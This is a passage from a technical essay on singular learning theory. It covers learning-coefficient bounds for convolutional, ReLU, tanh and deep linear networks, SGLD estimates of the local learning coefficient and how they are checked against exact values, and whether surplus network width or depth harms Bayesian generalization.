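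Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, bound the free energy of convolutional networks with and without skip connections, for bounded inputs. The networks have convolutional ReLU layers, then an average over all pixels in each channel, then fully connected layers that output class probabilities. With or without skip connections, redundant filters do not increase the bound, because they can output zero like any other ReLU unit. Surplus fully connected layers do not increase it either.

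The two versions differ in the cost of surplus convolutional layers. Without skip connections, the bound is half the parameter count of the true network plus

$$\frac{(9h^2+h)}{2}$$

for each surplus convolutional layer, where $h$ is the number of filters in the last convolutional layer of the true network. With 64 filters, each surplus layer adds 18,464. With skip connections, the bound stays at half the parameter count of the true network, however many layers the learner has.

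The reason is that a surplus fully connected layer can apply any nearby invertible matrix, since the next layer can apply the inverse. A $3\times3$ convolution mixes neighbouring pixels, and another $3\times3$ convolution cannot in general reverse that. A surplus convolutional layer must therefore pass the image on nearly unchanged, so the proof fixes each of its weights between the $h$ relevant channels to within $1/\sqrt n$. A skip connection carries the image around the block, so the layers inside can output zero while their weights vary over an open region.

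Without skip connections, some of the increase in the upper bound on $\lambda$ comes from the proof. The centre weight of each nine-weight filter mixes channels without mixing pixels, and the first fully connected layer can undo that mixing and any positive bias. Only the other eight weights for each pair of channels need to be near zero, which lowers the increase in the bound per surplus layer to $4h^2$. The bound still grows with depth, but Nagayasu and Watanabe prove no matching lower bound, so it remains open whether $\lambda$ itself grows.

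The proof with skip connections also needs a correction. It makes every bias in the surplus layers negative, including the bias added where the skip connection rejoins the block. A negative bias there would lower the signal, and ReLU would cut off part of it. Making this one bias positive for the channels that carry the signal fixes this, because the fully connected layers can subtract the shift afterwards. The corrected proof requires at least two convolutional layers in each block, so that the last one receives only zeros from the layer before it and adds only its bias.

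### An experiment with small convolutional networks

Nagayasu's thesis tests these bounds on artificial images of $4\times4$ pixels in two classes. The average image of each class has the value 0.5 or $-0.5$ at every pixel, and each individual image adds random noise to its class average. Nagayasu trained a network with one convolutional layer of two filters on these images, then used the trained network as the true distribution and drew random labels from it. This network has 26 parameters, so $d_0/2=13$.

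The learners had one, two or three convolutional layers of four filters each. Nagayasu drew 1,000 samples from each posterior with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, and measured the error of the averaged prediction on 10,000 test examples. The table gives that error multiplied by $n$, averaged over ten runs, with the standard error in brackets. The thesis does not state the value of $n$.

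| Convolutional layers | Skip connections | $n\,\times$ test error | Bound in the thesis | $d/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | no | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 3 | no | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 2 | yes | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 3 | yes | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All five measured values are below $d/2$, the value for a regular model. Three of them exceed the theoretical upper bound, one by about three standard errors. The network with two layers and no skip connections had a smaller error than the one with a single layer, although its bound is larger. Nagayasu attributes this to the sampler, which needs long runs to converge in models with many parameters.

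The contrast between 58.4 and 15.6 looks like evidence that skip connections prevent the cost of extra depth. But in this experiment, each skip connection spans a single convolutional layer. Such a layer computes

$$\sigma\big(w*z+b+z\big)=\sigma\big((w+\delta)*z+b\big),$$

where $*$ stands for convolution and $\delta$ is the filter that passes an image on unchanged. A network with these skip connections is therefore the same model as one without them, with some of its weights shifted by 1. A shift does not change the learning coefficient. The prior hardly changes either, because it gives each weight a standard deviation of 100.

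Exact Bayesian predictions from the two networks would thus be almost identical, and in theory the networks have the same $\lambda$, so the gap of about 43 must come from the sampling. One possible cause is that a network with skip connections passes the image on when its weights are near zero, while the sampler for a plain network has to find filters close to $\delta$. The proof for skip connections does not cover blocks of one layer, so the bound of 13 does not apply to the last two rows. The bounds of 32 and 51 apply to both kinds of network. Testing the theorem would require blocks of two or more layers and a check that the sampler has converged.

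## Estimates of the learning coefficient in networks of growing size

Nobody has a formula for the learning coefficient of a transformer, or of most other networks in practical use. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient around the trained parameters by sampling nearby parameters and measuring how much the loss rises.

### How the estimate works

Let $J_n(w)$ be the training loss, which is minus the average log probability that the model at $w$ gives to the $n$ observed outputs. Let $w^*$ be the trained parameters. The method samples from the density

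$$p(w)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-n\beta\,J_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),$$

and the estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_n(w)\big]-J_n(w^*)\Big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ weakens the influence of the data when it is below 1. The term with $\gamma$ replaces the prior and pulls the samples back towards $w^*$.

This works because of the volume definition. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ near $w^*$, the parameters with $K$ close to $\varepsilon$ have a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler weights them by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, so $K$ follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying this mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

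A multiplicity above 1 lowers the estimate by about $(m-1)/\log(n\beta)$, which shrinks very slowly as $n\beta$ grows. For the two-weight network $abx$, with a true function of zero and the uniform prior used earlier, the learning coefficient is 0.5, but exact averaging gives 0.29 at $n\beta=30$ and 0.40 at $n\beta=10{,}000$.

To draw the samples, most researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss $J_B$ on a random batch $B$ of examples, pulls them towards $w^*$, and adds Gaussian noise $\xi_s$:

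$$w_{s+1}=w_s-\frac{\delta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla J_B(w_s)+\gamma\,(w_s-w^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\delta}\;\xi_s .$$

The next table lists the settings that *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used for small transformers.

| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $n\beta$ | how far the loss may rise, about $\lambda/(n\beta)$ | 30 |
| $\gamma$ | strength of the pull towards $w^*$ | 0.01 |
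| $\delta$ | step size | 0.00005 |
| batch size | noise in each gradient | 1,024 |
| chain length | time to spread out from $w^*$ | 4,000 steps, first 2,500 discarded |
| chains | independent repeats | 8 |

Watanabe proved in 2013 that the estimate is asymptotically unbiased if $\beta=1/\log n$. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that many researchers choose other values because the sampler then behaves better. Under Watanabe's rule, $n\beta=30$ would correspond to a dataset of only about 150 examples. If $\lambda$ were 100, the average rise in loss at $n\beta=30$ would be about 3, whereas the theorems concern rises that tend to zero.

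The pull also affects the result. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the average rise adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. A direction counts as a full half only if $h$ is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and flatter directions count for almost nothing.

### Checks against exact values

Estimates of the learning coefficient can be tested on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value for them. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau ran the first large test of this kind in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). They generated random networks, took the weights as the true parameters, and estimated the local learning coefficient at those weights.

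| Approximate size | Layers | Widths | Examples | Sampling steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

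The estimates were close to the formula's values at every size, including when Furman and Lau first trained the network by gradient descent and sampled around the resulting weights. Some chains diverged, which happens when the steps are too large. Steps that are too small leave the sampler too close to $w^*$ and make the estimate too low. Larger networks needed smaller steps, so Furman and Lau advise tuning the settings separately for each size.

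They also tested a ReLU network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 examples. SGLD gave almost exactly the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses the gradient on all the data. This shows that using random batches had little effect on the estimates. It does not show that either sampler estimated $\lambda$ accurately, because the exact value for this network is unknown.

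Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a flaw in the linear test. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local coefficient over all perfect fits, but the test sampled around randomly chosen fits, where the local coefficient can be larger. For example, if a network has ten $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrices, nine invertible and one of rank 500, the local coefficient is 500,000, because changes to the rank-500 matrix can move the product in every direction. The formula gives 443,750. This 13% gap is hard to see on a logarithmic plot that covers networks from a thousand to 100 million parameters.

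Their own benchmark removes the flaw by computing the exact local learning coefficient at each tested parameter. It uses the most degenerate perfect fits in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and randomly chosen perfect fits in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. SGLD's estimates were accurate at the random fits but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In the larger networks, its average error came close to zero only at step sizes where many chains diverged.

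SGLD with RMSProp, which rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. It overestimated at the random fits, though with less variance. When its steps were too large, its estimates were obviously wrong, far above $d/2$. In a four-layer transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without warning.

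No theorem explains why the sampling works. The usual guarantees require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, and the gradient of a deep linear network grows faster. Deep linear networks are also an easy test, because their $\lambda$ is always half the codimension. For a tanh network learning the zero function, $\lambda$ is much smaller than half the codimension, and nobody has checked the sampler against exact values for wide tanh networks.

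### Few experiments vary only width or depth

One could test the results of the earlier sections by fixing a true function, widening or deepening the network, and plotting the estimated learning coefficient against the number of parameters. Few such experiments exist, and there appear to be none for tanh or ReLU networks.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimates the learning coefficient of linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one hidden layer of $H$ units, where $H$ ranges from 1 to 100. The experiment used 500 examples and ten repeats at each of 20 widths. Leaving out its constant term, the fitted curve was $87.3H-0.43H^2$. The exact value for a true map of rank $H$ is $100H-0.5H^2$, so the fit is 11% to 13% too low across this range.

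In this experiment the data came from a network of the same width, so the true map became more complex as the network widened and no unit was redundant. With a fixed true map of rank 2, $\lambda$ would rise from 198 at $H=2$ to 3,799.5 at $H=100$ and level off at 5,000 from $H=197$, well beyond the widths tested.

Lakkapragada also trained ReLU autoencoders with 100 inputs, two layers of 128 units and a bottleneck of varying size. The estimate grew linearly with the bottleneck size ($R^2=0.998$), but the dimension of the data grew with it. Lakkapragada reports, without giving numbers, that a wide ReLU network had a lower estimate than a linear model on the same sine-wave task.

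Furman and Lau plotted exact values of $\lambda$ for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. These values fell with depth, but the task changed too. Furman and Lau chose each layer's width at random between 100 and 2,000, so the narrowest layer of an 800-layer network has about 102 units on average, and the true map's rank cannot exceed that. Much of the fall may therefore come from the narrowest layer's width rather than from depth.

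*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compared estimates of $\lambda$ for the Pythia transformer language models with how far one can compress them, for example by storing their weights less precisely. The two were closely related, in some cases linearly. This supports using the estimate as a practical measure of complexity, but does not test how $\lambda$ depends on network size.

The choice of training algorithm can affect the estimate as much as the network's size does. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) trained the same one-block transformer on addition modulo 113 with seven different optimizers. The estimate restricted to the block's feed-forward layer ranged from 0.4 to 756, although the number of parameters was the same. The value of 0.4 came from a network in which that layer had stopped receiving any information about the input. A study of width would have to separate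 the effect of the optimizer from the effect of width.

### Reading the coefficient without sampling

Shirodkar's main method works without sampling, using a direction in parameter space along which the output barely changes, such as turning on a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. If a move of size $s$ changes the output like $s^k$, then $K$ grows like $s^{2k}$ and the direction has a coefficient of $1/(2k)$. The Fisher information along the direction grows like $s^{2(k-1)}$, so the slope on a log-log plot gives $k$. In trained linear networks with three, four and five matrices, the method gave $k=3.00$, 4.02 and 5.07, close to the number of matrices.

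Shirodkar combines the directions using Watanabe's rules for sums and products to get a coefficient for the whole model. For orders 2 and 3, the sum rule gives $5/12$ and the product rule gives $1/6$. The method recovered the exact $\lambda$ and multiplicity in twelve such cases, including chains of two to five single weights.

It failed for linear networks with wider layers. The table lists Shirodkar's five cases, all with a true map of zero.

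| Layer widths | Combined from directions | Upper bound from exponents | Exact $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3-2-3 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4-2-4 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3-3-3 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3-2-2-3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The reason is that the perfect fits that determine $\lambda$, such as the pairs of rank-1 matrices in the 2-2-2 network, involve many weights at once and can't be found by looking at any single weight. The method gives $d/2$ for two matrices because it counts every weight as an ordinary parameter, and $1/2$ for three because it treats all the weights as one product.

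Shirodkar detects these cases and then uses Aoyagi's formula for the architecture, so the right answer comes from the formula rather than from a measurement. Without the formula, the method gives only a range that must contain $\lambda$. Shirodkar checked this range for networks with widths 20-$h$-$h$-20, up to $h=128$. The lower end is never above $1/2$. When the true map is zero, the upper end is $10h$, or 1,280 at $h=128$, while $\lambda$ is 200 at every $h$ from 39 upward. The range therefore cannot show that the coefficient has stopped growing.

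### Does the estimate measure the learning coefficient?

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that although $\hat\lambda$ measures the size of the low-loss region at a given scale, in realistic networks this is rarely the geometric quantity in Watanabe's theorems. Its example is the 128-unit tanh network discussed earlier, which learns the zero function from normally distributed inputs.

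The network's output is expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution, so $K$ is half the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, the squared coefficient of degree $k$ falls roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$, so that term has little effect until there are about $e^{\pi\sqrt k}$ examples. With a million examples, only the odd degrees up to 19 have much effect. Each of these ten terms adds at most $1/2$, so the estimate should be at most about 5. The essay predicts that the estimate grows like $(\log n)^2$, and the results of its sampling experiment agree.

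The essay compares this growth with its limit of 64, which would take all 128 terms and about $6\times10^{21}$ examples to reach. The corrected limit of about 5.7, from Kurumadani's bound, takes only about 11 terms. By the same decay law, the eleventh term starts to matter at about two million examples, so reaching the corrected limit would take roughly that many at least.

The objection is much stronger for wider networks. With 10,000 units, $\lambda$ is 50, and the hundredth term starts to matter only at about $2\times10^{19}$ examples. At a million examples, the estimate would stop rising at around 100 units, so a plot of estimates against width would wrongly suggest that $\lambda$ approaches a limit.

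Estimates can also fall below the theoretical value when the model has no singularities. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 examples with inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and found estimates below half the number of coefficients. Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, so the model is regular and $\lambda$ is exactly half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to singularities caused by the restricted inputs.

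The estimates are low because many changes to the coefficients have effects too small to detect. On this interval, $x^{40}$ and $x^{42}$ differ by only 0.000014 in mean square, so shifting weight from one to the other adds less than 0.001 to the estimate instead of $1/2$. At degree 1,000, the 500 examples also constrain at most 500 directions, so even perfect sampling gives an estimate of at most 250, while $\lambda$ is 500.5.

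The essay also argues that exact singularities are fragile, because a small change in the task removes them. A forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, compares the habit of explaining measurements by singularities to treating every physical system as a harmonic oscillator, an approximation that is accurate only in a limit.

### The estimate as a measure at a finite scale

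The reply is that the estimate is useful without the limit. Furman and Lau note that the 2023 paper that introduced the SGLD version presented it only as a complexity measure inspired by the learning coefficient. The mathematical basis is an identity. Write $Z(\tau)=\int e^{-\tau K(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$ and let $\hat\lambda(\tau)$ be $\tau$ times the average of $K$ at $n\beta=\tau$. Then

$$\hat\lambda(\tau)=-\tau\,\frac{d}{d\tau}\log Z(\tau),\qquad -\log Z(n)=\int_0^n\frac{\hat\lambda(\tau)}{\tau}\,d\tau .$$

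For both singular and regular models, an estimate at any scale is the rate at which the complexity penalty is growing at that scale, and estimates at many scales add up to the total penalty. The essay accepts this use, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the number and how to explain it.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) distinguishes the value at a finite scale from its theoretical limit. The finite-scale value depends partly on $\gamma$, the strength of the pull toward the checkpoint. If the loss near a checkpoint is linear with nonzero gradient $g$, the standard estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2/\gamma$, which is negative, although a learning coefficient cannot be. This matters for estimates taken during training, when the parameters are not yet at a minimum.

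Cai estimates the learning coefficient from the variance of the loss instead of its average. When $n\beta K$ follows a gamma distribution, its variance also equals $\lambda$, and the variance does not depend on the loss at $w^*$. Random batches inflate the variance, so Cai evaluates the loss several times at each sampled parameter and subtracts the batch noise. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The corrected estimate fell until the middle of training and then rose in all five networks, while the uncorrected estimate fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

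Hitchcock and Hoogland defend the estimates on the grounds that researchers mostly compare them, for example at different stages of training, so their order matters more than their exact values. Comparisons between widths are harder to defend this way, because each network size needs its own step size. Shirodkar notes that the sampler's estimates drift away from the exact coefficient as networks get wider. Shirodkar also sampled 18 transformer checkpoints, and only 11 gave a positive estimate on which the chains agreed.

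## What a bounded coefficient says about networks with too many parameters

The results for linear and ReLU networks suggest a simple argument about networks with far more parameters than the true function needs:

1. As the network grows, its learning coefficient $\lambda$ stays below a fixed number.
2. After $n$ examples, the network's generalization error is $\lambda/n$.
3. So the surplus parameters do no harm.

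Nagayasu and Watanabe come close to this when they conclude that the Bayesian error of an oversized ReLU network stays below a constant set by the true distribution. Their argument relies on the unstated assumptions that there are enough examples for $\lambda/n$ to describe the error, that the terms left out of the formula are small, that a small network can compute the truth exactly, and that the learner is Bayesian.

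The bound on $\lambda$ holds for linear networks, for polynomial activation functions with trained output weights, and for ReLU networks on bounded inputs, but not for tanh networks. Even where it holds, extra units can still increase $\lambda$. In the earlier linear example with a true map of rank 3, $\lambda$ rises from 295.5 to 5,000 before it levels off. The ReLU bound suits the argument better because it equals half the parameter count of the smallest network that computes the true function.

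### How many examples the formula needs

The formula $\lambda/n$ describes a fixed network as $n$ grows. Watanabe's 2026 theorem on wide tanh networks assumes that the numbers of inputs and outputs are much smaller than $H$, and that $H$ is much smaller than $n$. Large networks often have more parameters than examples, and in that case the theorem gives no information about the error.

The value $\lambda=50$ for a tanh network with one input, one output, 10,000 units and a true function of zero describes sample sizes that nobody will ever reach. It comes from input weights that shrink like $n^{-1/402}$. This factor is 0.97 at a million examples, 0.63 at $10^{80}$, and one half at about $10^{121}$. The derivation treats powers of $n$ as large and constant factors as negligible, but here a factor of 2 in the size of the weights matters as much as multiplying $n$ by $10^{121}$.

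The same network with random, fixed input weights gives a better idea of the error at ordinary sample sizes. For inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$ and standard normal weights, Watanabe finds that its error is, to leading order,

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{n\nu_h}{n\nu_h+1},$$

where the $\nu_h$ are the eigenvalues of the $H\times H$ matrix that holds the average products $\tanh(b_hx)\tanh(b_kx)$. A direction adds a full half to the coefficient only if $n\nu_h$ is well above 1. The eigenvalues fall very fast, because a few low-degree polynomials approximate all the functions $\tanh(b_hx)$ well. A rough estimate for 10,000 units and a million examples is that only about ten directions count, so the error is about $5/n$. The error would approach its limiting form, $5{,}000/n$, only after more than $10^{1000}$ examples.

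These eigenvalues also limit the free energy. With fixed input weights, the complexity penalty is on average at most $\tfrac12\sum_h\log(1+n\nu_h)$, or roughly 50 at a million examples. Training the input weights as well cannot raise the average free energy, by the Jensen argument in the section on smooth activation functions, so the fully trained network's total error over a million successive predictions is also at most roughly 50. For the same million examples, the asymptotic term $\lambda\log n$ is 691.

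Neither the growth of $\lambda$ in tanh networks nor a bounded $\lambda$ therefore shows whether extra units are harmful at ordinary sample sizes. How the error depends on $H$ when $n$ is fixed remains an open question. In the estimate above, $n$ and $H$ enter only through their product, so a network 100 times wider has the same penalty as the original network would have with 100 times as many examples. This raises the estimate from about 50 to about 80.

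Watanabe accepts that the behaviour of very wide networks depends on how one takes the limit, and asks for limits that preserve the layered structure. In a comment on an online critique of the theory, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested stating openly what people want to know, such as the error at finite $n$, alongside what the theory currently provides. Foré also counts the study of singular models at finite $n$ as part of singular learning theory. This is a fair defence of the field, but in making it Foré concedes that a bound on $\lambda$ does not answer the question about the error at finite $n$.

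*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) compares two limits, one in which the input dimension goes to infinity before the width does and one in which both grow in a fixed ratio. The two limits give the same predictions at every sample size if the activation function has no second-degree Hermite component, as with tanh. For other activation functions, the predictions agree only when there are many more examples than parameters. Exchanging two limits can therefore leave the predictions unchanged, but this has to be proved for each case.

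*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies Bayesian networks whose width grows with the input dimension, near the point where they can fit all the data exactly. This setting is much closer to practice than a fixed network with unlimited data. But the learner has the same architecture as the network that generated the data, so it has no surplus units and the calculation does not test whether they matter.

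### The cost that the coefficient leaves out

The learning coefficient determines the part of the penalty that grows like $\log n$. The rest stays bounded as $n$ grows, but it can depend on the size of the network and can be large for ReLU networks.

Suppose a network has one input in $[-1,1]$, $H$ hidden ReLU units with biases, and no output bias. The true function is zero, and every weight and bias has a standard normal prior. A unit with weight $b$ and bias $c$ outputs zero on all inputs if $c<-|b|$. In the $(b,c)$ plane, this region is a wedge with a right angle at the origin. The prior is the same in every direction, so the wedge has probability $1/4$.

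All $H$ units are silent together with probability $4^{-H}$, and $K$ is then exactly zero. Applying Nagayasu and Watanabe's inequality for the free energy to this region gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]-nS\ \le\ -\log 4^{-H}=H\log4$$

for every $n$. With 10,000 units the right side is about 13,900, although $\lambda=0$.

The left side is the sum of the average generalization errors over the first $n$ predictions. This total is at most 13,900 for any $n$, so the average generalization error can exceed 0.1 at no more than about 139,000 sample sizes. The bound is much weaker for any particular $n$. Over the first 10,000 predictions, it allows a mean error of 1.39 per prediction, which is not a useful guarantee.

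But $H\log4$ is only an upper bound, and at ordinary sample sizes a different argument gives a much smaller one. If the hidden weights are again fixed, the units are ReLU and the inputs are uniform, the $j$-th largest eigenvalue is about $0.03\,H/j^4$. The penalty is then at most about $2.2\,(0.03\,nH)^{1/4}$ plus a small correction, which is about 300 for 10,000 units and a million examples. At that width, the silent-unit bound $H\log4$ becomes the smaller one only beyond several trillion examples.

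Although $\lambda$ is 0 at every width, the best simple bound at realistic sample sizes grows with both $n$ and $H$. It grows slowly with width, only doubling when the network is 16 times as wide.

Much of the dependence on width comes from the prior. With standard normal output weights, a wider network produces larger outputs before any data are observed, and the data must rule these out. If the output weights instead have variance $1/H$, the factor $H$ cancels, and the bound at a million examples is about 35 at any width. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the same under both priors, because both are positive at the perfect fits, even though extra width raises the bound much more under the first.

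If the output weights are smaller still, the prior probability of fitting a function again falls with width, but in a different way. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks whose output is the average over the last hidden layer, so each unit's contribution has a factor of $1/H$. Under the prior, a very wide network of this kind computes almost zero everywhere. To compute anything else, a large share of its units must deviate from the prior together. The prior probability of fitting a given nonzero function to a fixed accuracy therefore falls like $e^{-Hs}$, where $s$ measures the complexity of the function.

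An ordinary Bayesian learner with a fixed number of examples would eventually find this cost too high and stay near zero. Vaintrob and Hänni therefore weight the training loss in proportion to the width, so that the evidence from the data keeps pace with the cost in prior probability. With this weighting, they prove that the following two statements are equivalent for families of functions on lists of $\pm1$ entries, at a fixed depth:

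- The infinitely wide network can learn the function from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the input dimension.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the function with an error that tends to zero.

One half of the proof puts a small network inside a wide one by making many noisy copies of each of the small network's units. Each copy lowers the log prior probability by a limited amount, so the total reduction is proportional to the width. The other half starts from the infinitely wide solution and selects polynomially many units that reproduce its output on every input.

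This result comes closest to showing that surplus width does no harm, and it does not require a small network to fit exactly. But "polynomial" allows a wide network to need many more examples than a narrow one, and the learner is not the ordinary posterior to which $\lambda/n$ applies.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, also find that the number of training examples needed grows linearly with the width. They consider networks that classify inputs into two classes and have weights restricted to $Q$ possible values, including zero. The learner draws random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. It needs about $-\log\tilde p$ divided by the allowed error examples, where $\tilde p$ is the probability that a random network computes the true function.

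For one hidden layer without biases, Buzaglo and colleagues bound $\tilde p$ from below in two steps. Enough hidden units copy the true network's weights. Every other unit has an outgoing weight of zero, after which its incoming weights can take any value. With $M$ inputs, $H^*$ true units and one output, this gives

$$-\log\tilde p\ \le\ (MH^*+H)\log Q .$$

For 10 inputs, 5 true units, 10,000 units in the learner and 8-bit weights ($Q=256$), the bound is about 55,700. Counting all 110,000 of the learner's weights gives a bound of about 610,000. In the smaller bound, each surplus unit adds as much as one weight instead of eleven. The width still accounts for more than 99% of that bound, so the guarantee is weak unless there are hundreds of thousands of examples.

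### When no small network computes the truth

The limits on $\lambda$ for a given true function assume that some network of moderate size computes it exactly. Real data rarely come from such a function. If the closest function in the model has divergence $\kappa$ from the truth, and no other function is equally close, Nagayasu's thesis gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\kappa+\frac{\lambda}{n}+\text{smaller terms},\qquad \mathbb{E}[F_n]=n(S+\kappa)+\lambda\log n+\text{smaller terms},$$

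where $\lambda$ now describes the parameters that compute the closest function. A larger network can lower $\kappa$ and raise $\lambda$ at the same time. Since $\lambda$ is divided by $n$ and $\kappa$ is not, a lower $\kappa$ always wins once there are enough examples.

Take the true function $x^2$ with $x$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, and a ReLU network with an output bias. Each active unit can put one bend into the output, so $u$ active units give a continuous curve of $u+1$ straight pieces. For even $u$, the best such curve has pieces of equal length, with half of the units active to the left of their bends and half to the right. A short calculation gives

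$$\kappa_u=\frac{2}{45\,(u+1)^4},\qquad \lambda_u=u+\tfrac12 .$$

The coefficient $\lambda_u$ is the sum of one half for the position of each bend, one half for each change of slope, and one half for the output bias. Silent units add nothing to it. The table gives $n\kappa_u+\lambda_u\log n$, the penalty without its bounded terms, for different numbers of active units in the same wide network.

| Examples | 0 active | 2 active | 4 active | 6 active | 8 active |
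|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **6.7** | 11.6 | 20.7 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| 10,000 | 449 | **28.5** | 42.2 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
| 100,000 | 4,450 | 83.7 | **58.9** | 76.7 | 98.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 44,451 | 583 | 133 | **108** | 124 |

The posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest penalty. At 100 examples the networks in that region compute a constant function, and at a million they compute a curve with seven pieces. A network with only two hidden units would have an error of about 0.00055 at a million examples. Because of its surplus units, a wider network that uses six has an error of about 0.000025, which is 22 times smaller.

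The limiting value of $\lambda$, by contrast, grows without bound as the network gets wider. With unlimited data, a network with $H$ units, for even $H$, uses all of them, so $\lambda=H+\tfrac12$. For 10,000 units this is 10,000.5, about two thirds of $d/2$, but the posterior would use all the units only after about $3\times10^{22}$ examples. The learning coefficient can therefore grow linearly with width while the error stays low at every sample size anyone will use.

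When the network is very wide, the bounded terms could be larger than every number in the table, but they change the comparison between columns much less. With standard normal weights and biases, each silent unit adds $\log4$, or about 1.4, to these terms, so having two more active units in a column reduces the contribution from silent units by about 2.8. The main uncertainty is the prior density at the weights that the active units need.

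Watanabe describes such changes as phase transitions. As the number of examples grows, the posterior can move abruptly from the neighbourhood of one singularity to that of another, and the functions the model effectively uses change with it. In the regression with fixed hidden weights, the set of available functions stays the same and these transitions don't occur.

The formula $\kappa+\lambda/n$ can fail when two different functions are equally close to the truth. In Nagayasu's example, the true function on $[-2,2]$ rises from 0 to 1, stays flat, and falls back to 0. The model is a single S-shaped unit, which can match either the rise or the fall but not both. Nagayasu proves that in such cases the free energy contains a term $-\mu\sqrt n$ with $\mu\ge0$. If $\mu$ is positive and the error has an asymptotic expansion, the error approaches its limit from below, at a distance of $\mu/(2\sqrt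 n)$, so more data eventually make the predictions worse on average.

Averaging the two functions is a more likely cause of this than Nagayasu's explanation, which is that the posterior concentrates on whichever function happens to fit the data better. Both functions predict new data equally well, so concentrating on one cannot help. Until one fits the data clearly better, the Bayesian average combines them, and the combination can be closer to the truth than either function.

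Nagayasu tested the prediction by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a mixture of four. The average loss rose from 2.569 at 100 examples to 2.586 at 500. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.011, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own.

### From the Bayesian average to a trained network

The theorems about $\lambda$ concern predictions averaged over the whole posterior, while practitioners usually train one network by gradient descent. Even a single network drawn from the posterior has a different error from the averaged prediction. In Watanabe's theory, its error is $(\lambda+\nu)/n$ on average when the truth is realizable, where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. A bound on $\lambda$ does not by itself bound $\nu$.

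*Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (2023) calculates the Bayesian error for networks whose width grows with the input dimension, when the true network has the learner's architecture and its weights come from the learner's prior. No training method can do better on average in that setting, so the result is a lower bound on the average error of gradient descent. The argument about surplus parameters needs an upper bound.

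Buzaglo and colleagues prove a guarantee for a single network drawn at random from those that classify all of the training data correctly. With enough training examples, most such networks predict new data well. As evidence that these networks resemble trained ones, the paper cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues, in which randomly drawn networks predicted new data about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The experiments support the comparison at small scale, where random drawing is feasible.

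Noisy labels make the difference between learners larger, because a network trained until it fits all the data must reproduce every wrong label, while a Bayesian learner with the right noise model need not. For networks with binary weights and threshold activations, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) bounds the negative log probability that a random network fits such data exactly. The bound contains the number of weights in the true network, a term proportional to the number of neurons in the learner, and the number of examples times the entropy of the label noise. If one label in ten is wrong, that entropy is about 0.33 nats per example. The last term grows in proportion to $n$, so collecting more data does not drive the resulting bound on the error to zero.

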